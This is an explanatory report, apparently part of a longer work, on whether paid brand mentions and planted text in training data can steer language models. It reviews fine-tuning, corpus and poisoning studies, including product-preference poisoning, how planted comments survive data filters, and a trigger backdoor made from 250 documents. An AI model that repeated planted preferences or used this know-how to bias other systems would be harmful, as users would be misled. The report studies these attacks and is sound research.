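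|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, narrative | 100% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, referencing | 100% | 97.5% | 84.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100% | 49.9% | 55.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0% | 92.5% | 68.0% | 81.2% |

Guessing would get about half of the indirect questions right, so Gemma's 55% after narrative training is barely better than chance. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better after narrative training, scoring 35.0% on two-hop questions, compared with 91.2% after referencing training. Zhang and colleagues also report a large gap on multiple-choice questions, but that result deserves less weight because the referencing text contains multiple-choice questions.

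They also looked for where the models stored what they had learned. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, so they undid the fine-tuning in some layers and kept it in others. After narrative training, answering simple questions correctly depended mainly on the middle layers, while tasks that needed more than completion depended on the lowest third. After referencing training, the lowest third mattered for both kinds of task.

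This suggested a remedy. They trained Llama 3 8B on the narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. Its two-hop score rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. The model had evidently not learned all it could from the plain statements the first time. Once it could predict the text from pairings alone, little loss remained to drive further learning.

The two kinds of text differ less cleanly than the paper's title suggests. The wrong cities in the referencing text vary at random while the right one is always there, so Copperton still shares more passages with Andoria than any other city does. Co-occurrence therefore remains in the referencing text, but it is not enough to predict the next word. The gap between training on plain statements and training on referencing text was also smaller with real facts. On questions that combined facts recently added to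 Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text, up from 27.4% before either.

For associative seeding, the study suggests that pairings are easy to teach and can persist even when a test prompt contains the word "not". This is a reason to worry about corrections that repeat a pairing to deny it. But the training text stated every fact affirmatively, and a model trained on pages that say "Tarnwick is not reliable" might learn something different.

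The study also suggests that a learned pairing helps a model complete text much more than it helps it reason. That may be enough for Tarnwick, because naming a brand when someone asks for a reliable helmet is close to completing a sentence. The pairing would help less if the user asked the assistant to work out which helmet suits a child who rides on gravel.

The narrative text was all plain assertions, so the study didn't directly test opinions or bare mentions. But if a model learns little more than a pairing from "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", a text that mentions the two names without asserting anything might teach it almost as much. Testing this would take a third set of texts with the same names and no claims. The experiment also used only 40 facts, and it fine-tuned models that already knew English well, whereas a brand's web pages usually reach a model in pretraining,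 mixed in with the rest of the training data.

### When an association reaches further

Later work partly confirms the gap between recalling something and using it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". This is a problem for a company whose paid articles all say "Tarnwick is reliable", because a buyer starts with the quality and wants the name. Varying the word order may not help, since Zhang and colleagues' narrative text put the names in both orders and results on reverse questions were still poor. The same research found that models handle reversals and simple deductions much better when the information is in the prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. A page that an AI search system retrieves might therefore support more reasoning than the same page would in training data.

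Other experiments show that associations spread well beyond the sentences models learn them from. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on statements about fictitious people. In one set, everyone linked to a given country also used a particular programming language, a connection the researchers chose arbitrarily. The training text gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only the country for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the models would predict the missing languages.

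They often did, even with only four complete examples per group. For real connections, such as living in Paris and speaking French, the models almost always ranked the right answer first. Results were uneven for arbitrary connections, such as those between countries and programming languages. Huang and colleagues scored each model by the average rank of the right answer, where 0 means first. A model that ranked the five possible programming languages above all other answers, but in random order, would average 2. OLMo-7B averaged 0.15, while Qwen-2-7B averaged 3.63, worse than that baseline.

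This limits the conclusion that pairings support only completion. Suppose that several helmet makers known for safety also sponsor road races, and that Tarnwick accurately reports that it sponsors one too. A model could extend "safe" to Tarnwick even if no page it trained on pairs the two. The association would then come from a true statement that Tarnwick chose to publish and from other companies' reputations. However, Huang and colleagues trained on short, uniform statements, and real web pages would rarely show the pattern so clearly.

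Variety in the training text also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025), which uses artificial text to separate factual links from the language around them, reports that models generalise less well to unfamiliar settings when diversity is low. A campaign that places a name in many kinds of articles should therefore work better than one that repeats the same sentence. But varied wording alone may not be enough, as Zhang and colleagues found with ten wordings per fact.

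Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of a model's existing facts it can build on. They took facts the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on others. If the model had learned "crab" for Paris, the correct answer for Munich was also "crab".

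Across 11 models and 70 such relations, generalisation was best where the model had stored the original fact in a form that a simple linear formula could read from its internal numbers. The correlations within each model were between 0.87 and 0.92. They stayed at 0.70 or higher after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the places occurred in pretraining text, and the size of each relation. Mehri and Schütze did not alter how a model stored a fact, so they have not shown that storage causes the difference in generalisation. But their results suggest that a model could learn to complete "Tarnwick helmets are" with "reliable" and still not use that association when it learns something new about helmets.

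## Corpus studies: do models follow the statistics of their training text?

If a model learns to associate words that appear together in its training text, its answers should reflect how often they do. Researchers can check this for models whose developers have published the training data. They count how often two names appear together, ask the model about them, and compare its answers with the counts. Nobody planted the text for these studies. Most of it is ordinary web pages, and most of the questions have a right answer, so the results apply only indirectly to the association between a brand and a quality such as "reliable".

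### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two public collections and picked out the main name in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the names are Dante and Florence. They then searched several large text collections, 2.1 terabytes in all, for documents that contain both names, which they called the question's relevant documents.

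They tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on these questions without letting them look anything up. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), got about 25% right when a question had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents.

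A document can be relevant in this sense without answering the question. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 relevant documents and found that 33% gave enough information to answer the question, 27% gave some, and 40% contained both names but nothing useful about the question. Their count therefore measures co-occurrence and includes both plain statements of fact and stray mentions.

People who answered the same kind of question did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't inherently harder. But the people had the background text in front of them and the models did not, which weakens this evidence.

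A better check tested whether models do well on questions about Dante because he is famous, regardless of how often he appears beside Florence. Overall, accuracy rose with all three counts: documents containing the question's name, the answer's name, and both. But among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, the separate counts no longer predicted accuracy, so a name's fame did not help when it rarely appeared with the answer.

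Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on the full training text and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on questions that had few to begin with, because the first model had also done badly on them. This is good evidence that the documents cause the right answers, but it doesn't show which documents do so, because the deletion removed both sentences that state where Dante was born and pages that merely mention him and Florence.

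Although the collections came from different projects, ranking the questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If that also holds for commercial developers' private collections, a pair of names that is common on the open web will be common in most of them.

### When the frequent partner is wrong

When asked where Dante was born, a model may answer "Florence" because it has learned the fact, or because Florence is the city that appears most often with his name in its training text. To tell these apart, researchers need questions where the word that appears most often with the name is the wrong answer.

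Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They used LAMA, a test of facts such as who owns a company or where a person died. All four models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that contained both parts of each fact, such as a company and its owner.

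Their paper is best known for an example in which a model says that Toronto is the capital of Canada, because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa". Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Andoria experiment, later cited this as an error that models make. Kang and Choi present it as hypothetical. Their observed errors, all from the largest model, GPT-J, include these:

| Question | Right answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
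|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where was the film *La Promesse* made? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. Among the facts whose right answers appeared least often with the subject, the figure was 95%. Part of that rise is expected, because a rarer right answer is easier to exceed. But random guesses would mostly be words that also rarely appear with the subject. In this group, GPT-J's wrong answers averaged 26% of the subject's co-occurrences by Kang and Choi's measure, compared with about 1% for the right answers.

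Of the evidence from corpus studies, errors like these come closest to showing the effect of a bare mention. A history of industrial research, for instance, can discuss Google and Bell Labs together without suggesting that one owns the other. Kang and Choi did not read the documents, so some may have contained false statements, but thousands of pages are unlikely to have misreported the owner of Bell Labs. If a model makes the same kind of error with helmet makers, a buyer who asks which company won the impact tests could get the name that appears most often in articles about impact tests.

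Kang and Choi then tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them on 70% of the facts. Scores rose a lot but were still linked to pretraining counts, and the models had trouble learning rare facts even when the fine-tuning examples stated them. Dropping up to half of the examples, starting with the most frequent pairs, helped the models memorise rare facts in the fine-tuning set but barely helped with rare facts outside it. This is discouraging for a company in Osterby's position, which might hope that a few accurate statements added later would outweigh years of pairings.

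### The court reporter

The German journalist Martin Bernklau's name often appeared alongside crimes because he had reported on trials in and around Tübingen for many years. In 2024, according to the German broadcaster SWR, he typed his name into Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and read that he was a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on widows. Copilot had falsely attributed to him the kind of crimes he had covered in court.

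A byline is one of the purest examples of a bare mention. It truthfully puts a reporter's name at the top of an article about someone else's offence, and does so hundreds of times over a career. A system that follows co-occurrence could therefore connect Bernklau with abuse and fraud even if nobody had written anything false about him.

The case does not prove that this is what happened. Copilot searches the web before it answers, so it may have retrieved his articles and confused the reporter with the defendant while summarising them. If so, training played little part. Outsiders could not inspect the training data or repeat the original search. We also cannot tell from one case how often this happens to the many other court reporters with bylines on similar stories.

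### The figure of 1,000 to 2,000 joint appearances

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is probably the source of the figure that the agency 5WPR gives its clients. The paper reports thresholds of about this size, but for something else.

Merullo and colleagues studied how models store relations such as "plays the instrument". When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a list of numbers representing Miles Davis, s, into another list, o, from which it produces "trumpet". The calculation runs through many layers, but for some relations a simple formula comes close to it:

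o ≈ W s + b

The table of numbers W and the list b are the same for every musician. To test the formula, the researchers used it to edit the model's representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model say "guitar" instead. The share of such edits that work is the relation's causality score, and a score above 0.9 means the model stores the relation in an almost perfectly linear way.

They fitted such formulas for about two dozen factual relations in three open models, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the two OLMo models, they could do this at eight points during training. In OLMo-7B, relations had causality scores above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a relation reached its threshold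 early or late in training. The causality score correlated with joint frequency at 0.82, more strongly than with the frequency of either name alone.

The threshold is an average over a whole relation, such as all musicians and their instruments, not the number of appearances a single pair needs. If the same holds for helmet makers and their qualities, Tarnwick could buy 2,000 mentions without raising the average much, or it could benefit from a linear form that coverage of its competitors had already produced.

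A model can also give right answers below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training text, and the causality score was 44%, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after five worked examples in the prompt. By 5WPR's account, it should have had no dependable link. A model can recall a fact without storing it in linear form, though that form may still be worth having, since Mehri and Schütze found that models generalise best from facts they store that way.

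Finally, Merullo and colleagues studied only facts. They left looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for later work, and the link between "Tarnwick" and "reliable" is of this looser kind. They also warn that three models are too few to establish how the threshold changes with model size, and the largest had only about 7 billion parameters. The study therefore does not support a rule that a brand needs 1,000 to 2,000 mentions.

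An agency could not easily check that it had met such a quota anyway. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate from a model's internal numbers how often names appeared in its training text. For single names, their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For pairs of names, they did barely better than guessing the average.

### What the correlations leave open

The answer that appears most often with a subject is usually correct. Kang and Choi tested a method that ignores meaning and picks the candidate that shares the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to plausible answers for each type of question, the method got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J. On most questions, then, a model that understood its training text would give the same answer as one that only counted names, so a high correlation between counts and accuracy doesn't show which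 kind a model is.

Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation for brands than for poets. Kandpal and colleagues could separate Dante's fame from his appearances beside Florence because their thousands of questions included famous names with rare answers. For a brand such as Osterby, counts can't separate fame from quality, and the same problem weakens the vendors' correlations. The deletion experiment controls for such hidden causes when the association is a fact. None of these studies did the same for qualities, for example by removing every page that pairs one car maker with "reliable" and training the model again.

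### State media and favourable answers

In the largest study of slant rather than facts, Waight, Yang and colleagues ask whether the news a state writes for its own public influences what models say about that state (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026).

They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text made for training models, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with the articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between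 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites, where people and organisations had copied or adapted the official wording. A developer who excluded state outlets by web address would fail to remove most of the material.

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The unscripted news was similar to the scripted news in topic and length and came from the same years. They then trained each version to follow instructions and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used a separate model to judge whether each version's answers were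 more favourable to the government than the original model's.

A result of 50% would mean no change. After 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was close to 80%. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

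The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most useful part of the experiment for associative seeding. Both sets covered the same subjects, so they presumably named the same leaders and institutions about as often. If only the frequency of those names mattered, the two sets should have had about the same effect. The scripted articles had a larger effect, which suggests that it also mattered how they described the names or how consistently they repeated the same phrases.

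The experiment can't show what text without false claims would do on its own, because Waight and colleagues did not sort the articles into true and false. Official news of this kind mixes several of the four kinds of planted text. A report that a congress opened and that delegates applauded is a selected truth. The statement that a political system reflects the will of the people is closer to an opinion, since no record can confirm or refute it. Some articles surely contain false claims too. A smaller test in the same study, on the vaccination schedules that health authorities publish, suggested that institutions other than state media can also influence models, though a model that repeats a country's own schedule is stating a fact.

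The order of training also favours a large effect, because the model processed the new articles last and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and say it shows a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

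### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by comparing their answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English. A model draws more on Chinese text when someone asks in Chinese. If state media in the training data affects the answers, those given in Chinese should be more favourable to China.

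Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which answer was to the question asked in Chinese. For questions about China, they picked that answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT.

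Waight and colleagues then widened the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press is less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so it doesn't result from some languages sounding more positive.

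This is still a correlation across countries. Where governments control the press, citizens may also avoid criticising them in forums and blogs, and the missing criticism could bias a model as much as the official articles do. Waight and colleagues reasonably count this self-censorship as part of state influence, but a company that buys favourable articles can't remove the unfavourable ones.

In products that search the web, retrieval alone could create a similar gap. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when a question was in a country's own language, 16.7% of AI systems' citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) begins a broader survey of training data, identifying state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the text collections that developers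 use for pretraining.

The Chinese government wrote most of this material for Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues think its influence on models has so far been indirect and probably unintentional. They suggest that such influence is strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data. A helmet maker writing in English would publish little by comparison, and English is abundant in training data.

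### Larger and newer models

Larger models answer more questions correctly, whether the facts are common or rare in the training text. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found the largest BLOOM model over four times as accurate as the smallest. But models of all sizes did worse on rare facts. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts through size alone. Giving the model a relevant page helped much more than increasing its size. Kang and Choi found that the link with co-occurrence persisted in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they had to use counts from the Pile because OpenAI's training data is unpublished.

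That estimate is now out of date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it, which earlier studies had treated as the same thing. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could answer ordinary questions about it, regardless of wording. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, including most of the obscure ones.

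Recall still varied with a fact's popularity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages, so they measured popularity rather than the number of training documents. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. When the model reasoned before answering, this gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

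Their results also qualify the earlier finding that models struggle to reverse what they have learned. Most models did worse on reversed questions, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. So a model that fails to come up with Tarnwick on its own might still pick it from a list. Reasoning also reduced the gap between forward and reversed questions, from 9 points to 2 in GPT-5.

The number of times a fact appears in training text therefore matters less than it did for whether a strong model stores the fact, and more for whether the model recalls it. Someone selling mentions may need only a few pages to get a new brand into a model's memory, but an assistant asked for recommendations will still tend to produce the names that are easiest to recall. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers value it as training data, and most small brands have no article there.

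Newer models show no sign of being less slanted. In the original comparisons, the larger models had a wider gap between their Chinese and English answers: GPT-4o's answer to the Chinese question was the more favourable one 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, has since helped repeat the main tests on current models, and all of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. The political science site Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

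The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media far more often than the earlier ones, which completed between 3% and 10% of them. They completed ordinary web phrases more often too, so the increase mainly reflects better memorization. But a model that memorizes better needs fewer repetitions to learn a slogan from any source.

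## Training experiments with planted preferences

Corpus studies can't separate a brand's fame from its quality. To separate them, researchers plant sentences that favour one brand in a model's training data, train another model without those sentences, and compare the two models.

Most people who run such experiments work in computer security. They call the planted text "poison" and want to know whether an attack works, so they rarely distinguish demonstrably false sentences from the rest.

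### Moving a word among its neighbours

One early experiment used text that contained no statements. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) added short strings of words to a copy of Wikipedia and trained word vectors on it. They used GloVe and the version of word2vec that Levy and Goldberg had analysed, both of which learn from which words appear near each other. Some strings contained only the word they wanted to move and the target they wanted to move it towards. Others put the word among ten words that usually surround the target.

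The longer strings rely on the fact that two words can have similar vectors without appearing together. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible". But "terrible" ranks 3,675th by PMI with "horrible", since writers tend to use one or the other.

Schuster and colleagues tried this on 100 random pairs of common words, adding at most 1,250 strings per pair. In GloVe, the median rank of a word among its target's neighbours rose from about 192,000th to 2nd. In word2vec, it rose from about 183,000th to 37th. Strings containing only the word and its target raised the median rank to 3rd in GloVe but only to 1,079th in word2vec, where surrounding the word with words that often appear near the target worked much better.

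Made-up words were easy to move. In GloVe, adding a few hundred strings made more than half of them the nearest neighbour of a target such as "iOS", and adding 700 almost always worked. A made-up word has no earlier uses to outweigh, and neither does a new brand such as Tarnwick.

These strings are the closest to bare mentions in any of the experiments, and they show that pairing words without making any claim can change what a model learns. But GloVe and word2vec give each word the same vector in every sentence, and learn only from which words occur near each other. A transformer can also learn from how a sentence relates the words, so mentions might account for a much smaller part of what it learns.

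### A good name from correctly labelled examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned transformers of up to 11 billion parameters on ten sets of examples that taught them to judge, for instance, whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic. They planted texts that mention James Bond in five of the sets. In one version of the experiment, every planted text was positive and correctly labeled as such. In one of these texts, a reviewer found the characters a bit bland but thought James Bond had saved the film.

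They then gave the models 13 new tasks, such as detecting insults and hate speech, using negative texts with James Bond's name inserted. Models trained on 100 correctly labelled examples misjudged 55.6% of these texts as positive. The figure rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. The models' positive association with the name had carried over to tasks for which no examples had been planted.

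A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in this material, because the texts are opinions and the labels are accurate. However, using accurate labels made the method less efficient. When Wan and colleagues instead planted negative texts labeled "positive", 100 examples produced a misjudgment rate of 92.8%, higher than the rate from 400 accurately labeled examples.

The researchers chose honest examples that differed from ordinary praise. The texts repeated the name, and a model would otherwise have taken them for negative, so the name became the best clue to the label. The planted texts made up roughly 2% of the examples, and the models went through them ten times. A company can publish as many web pages as it likes, but getting examples into a developer's fine-tuning data is usually harder, although some developers collect them from users.

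### Planting preferences in pretraining

Web pages reach a model mostly through pretraining. For *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. This team, which is not the one behind the Andoria experiment, planted short conversations in which a user asks an assistant to compare two things and the assistant always prefers the same one. Fifty comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, with the winner chosen at random. Another fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The conversations made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens.

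To test a model, they asked it a new question about the same pair and compared the probabilities it gave to two answers. The planted preference had worked if, for example, the model gave a higher probability to an answer that praised HP's ink efficiency over Epson's than to the reverse.

The models trained on planted text favoured the planted side more often than the other models did, for both products and facts. They still did so after fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

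The product comparisons are mostly opinions, and the factual ones are false claims. Comparing the two halves doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood, because the rest of the training text is much more consistent about the height of Everest than about whether HP or Epson makes the better printer.

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested product preferences in more natural text and at much lower rates (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). They reused three of the earlier pairs, favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favour the chosen brand, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

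The planted text came in three formats. One looked like a chat transcript with labels for the user and the assistant, another used only the labels "Q" and "A", and the last had no labels. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text.

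They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference. Before fine-tuning, the largest model scored 52.5% without planted text. Transcripts at the 0.001% rate raised this to 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 percentage points. A hundred times as much text, at the 0.1% rate, raised it to 71.5%, a shift of 19.0 points, which is less than twice as large.

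The shifts for all five sizes, in percentage points and for the transcript format, were:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
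| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The test question names two brands, and the test compares two prewritten answers about them. A buyer who asks for a comfortable car names neither Citroen nor Renault, so a model that has learned to prefer one over the other might still recommend a Toyota.

### What is left after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift fell to 2.3 points at the lowest rate and 2.6 at the highest. With only 20 test questions for each of three pairs, shifts this small are hard to tell from chance. At 709 million parameters, the shift was actually smaller at the highest rate than at the lowest.

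After fine-tuning, unlabelled text, the format most like an ordinary article or comment, had the weakest effect in the larger models. Before fine-tuning, it had shifted the largest model by 18.2 points at the 0.1% rate, about as much as the other formats, but none of that shift remained afterwards (−0.3 points). In the smallest model, unlabelled text left a shift of 9.0 points after fine-tuning, more than either of the other formats.

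This weakens the case for paying for mentions, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning erases a planted preference. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its planted text before fine-tuning, but in a chat format afterwards. The preference may have remained without showing up in chats. That would also help to explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose planted text was all chats, still found a bias after fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Either way, their result is a reason not to assume that the decline in the table would also occur in larger models.

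Developers' later training can also change which brands a model prefers, even when that training doesn't mention any brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and also to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the models most often picked a different brand from the one they most often named. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks.

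Parikh then tracked three open models through their training stages. After pretraining, the recommended brands were already associated with advice. One model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, but continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Fine-tuning on example answers mostly did not change the choice between the two brands. DPO shifted it by 11 to 24 points towards the brand that models generally pick, although these brands rarely appeared in its training data. In one set of 260,000 answer pairs, the preferred answer named the category's favoured brand only three times.

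Parikh suspects that the models that judge answers during DPO pass on their own preferences to the model being trained, but has only partial evidence. If so, Tarnwick's planted preference would have to both fit those preferences and survive fine-tuning. The browser example also suggests that the wording around a name matters. A page that says "we recommend Tarnwick" may create a more useful association than one that only makes the name familiar, though Parikh planted no text and so did not test this.

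### Which kinds of text these experiments planted

Graf and colleagues print nine of their planted answers, and all nine begin with a comparison. Several of these comparisons are opinions, such as that Citroen offers better comfort than Renault. No one can verify this from records, because drivers want different things from a seat.

But at least five of the nine include a claim that a fact-checker could test. One states that "Most top cargo carriers exclusively use Boeing aircraft", which could be checked against the airlines' fleet lists. Another cites studies in which people had milder reactions to Pfizer's vaccine than to Moderna's. Others mention the range of Citroen's electric cars, the Pfizer vaccine's protection against new variants, and how many countries prefer that vaccine. Graf and colleagues chose these reasons to vary the text and did not sort them into true and false.

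Each of the nine does more than mention a brand. Both brands appear in every question and answer, but the answer puts the favoured brand first and usually names it more often. The models could therefore have learned that Citroen is better, or just that "Citroen" tends to come first and appear more often when a question mentions both brands. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because swapping the names changes both the claim and the order.

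The experiment shows that a mixture of opinions and checkable claims can change a model's preferences before fine-tuning. It would be surprising if the opinions had contributed nothing, but nobody has measured their share, so the experiment is not a clean test of associative seeding.

### From a web comment to the training data

Planted text has no effect on a model unless it gets into the training data, and developers discard most of what they collect. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that one kind of planted text, readers' comments on other people's web pages, would get in. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the altered pages through the open software used to build Dolma 3, a recent training set.

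They multiplied three probabilities:

- 0.034, the share of pages that have a comment section;
- 0.719, the share of inserted comments that remain when software extracts the text from a page;
- 0.055, the share of those that remain after filters for spam-like text, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Out of 10,000 pages, about 340 have comment sections. The extracted text would include the comment on about 244 of these, and about 13 of those would pass the filters. A comment that is already on a page has an estimated 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of being extracted and passing the filters.

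Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). But planted text would reach 0.13% only if someone tried to comment on every page in the archive. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam protection on live sites, and it comes from a single set of filters. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could lower the share further by treating comments separately from the rest of a page.

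The 0.13% also can't be compared with the 0.1% rate in the training experiment, because the first counts documents and the second counts tokens. A planted comment averages 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, and the page around it is usually much longer. The estimate doesn't apply to placements either. A paid article doesn't need a comment section, and its whole text is about the client's subject, so its chances could be quite different.

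Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to 300 documents, 65.3% still contained the planted preference. Planted strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. Rewriting is meant to preserve a passage's meaning, which protects a fluent opinion. A bare mention might be dropped as unimportant, but Graf and colleagues did not test any.

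### Why 250 documents is not a threshold for associations

The best-known number in this field, 250 planted documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a rare trigger phrase precedes random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but didn't require more planted documents.

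The experiment doesn't show that 250 articles will make a model recommend a brand, though an agency could easily use it to promise that. It concerns a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the rest of the training data doesn't compete with the planted behaviour. A new name such as Tarnwick is also rare, but a buyer doesn't type it. She asks about safe helmets, and thousands of pages in the training data link those words to Osterby and other makers.

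The outcome differs too, since a preference can shift by any amount, while a model either produces gibberish after the trigger or doesn't. Souly and colleagues' planted documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. Further training on clean text weakened another of their backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German.

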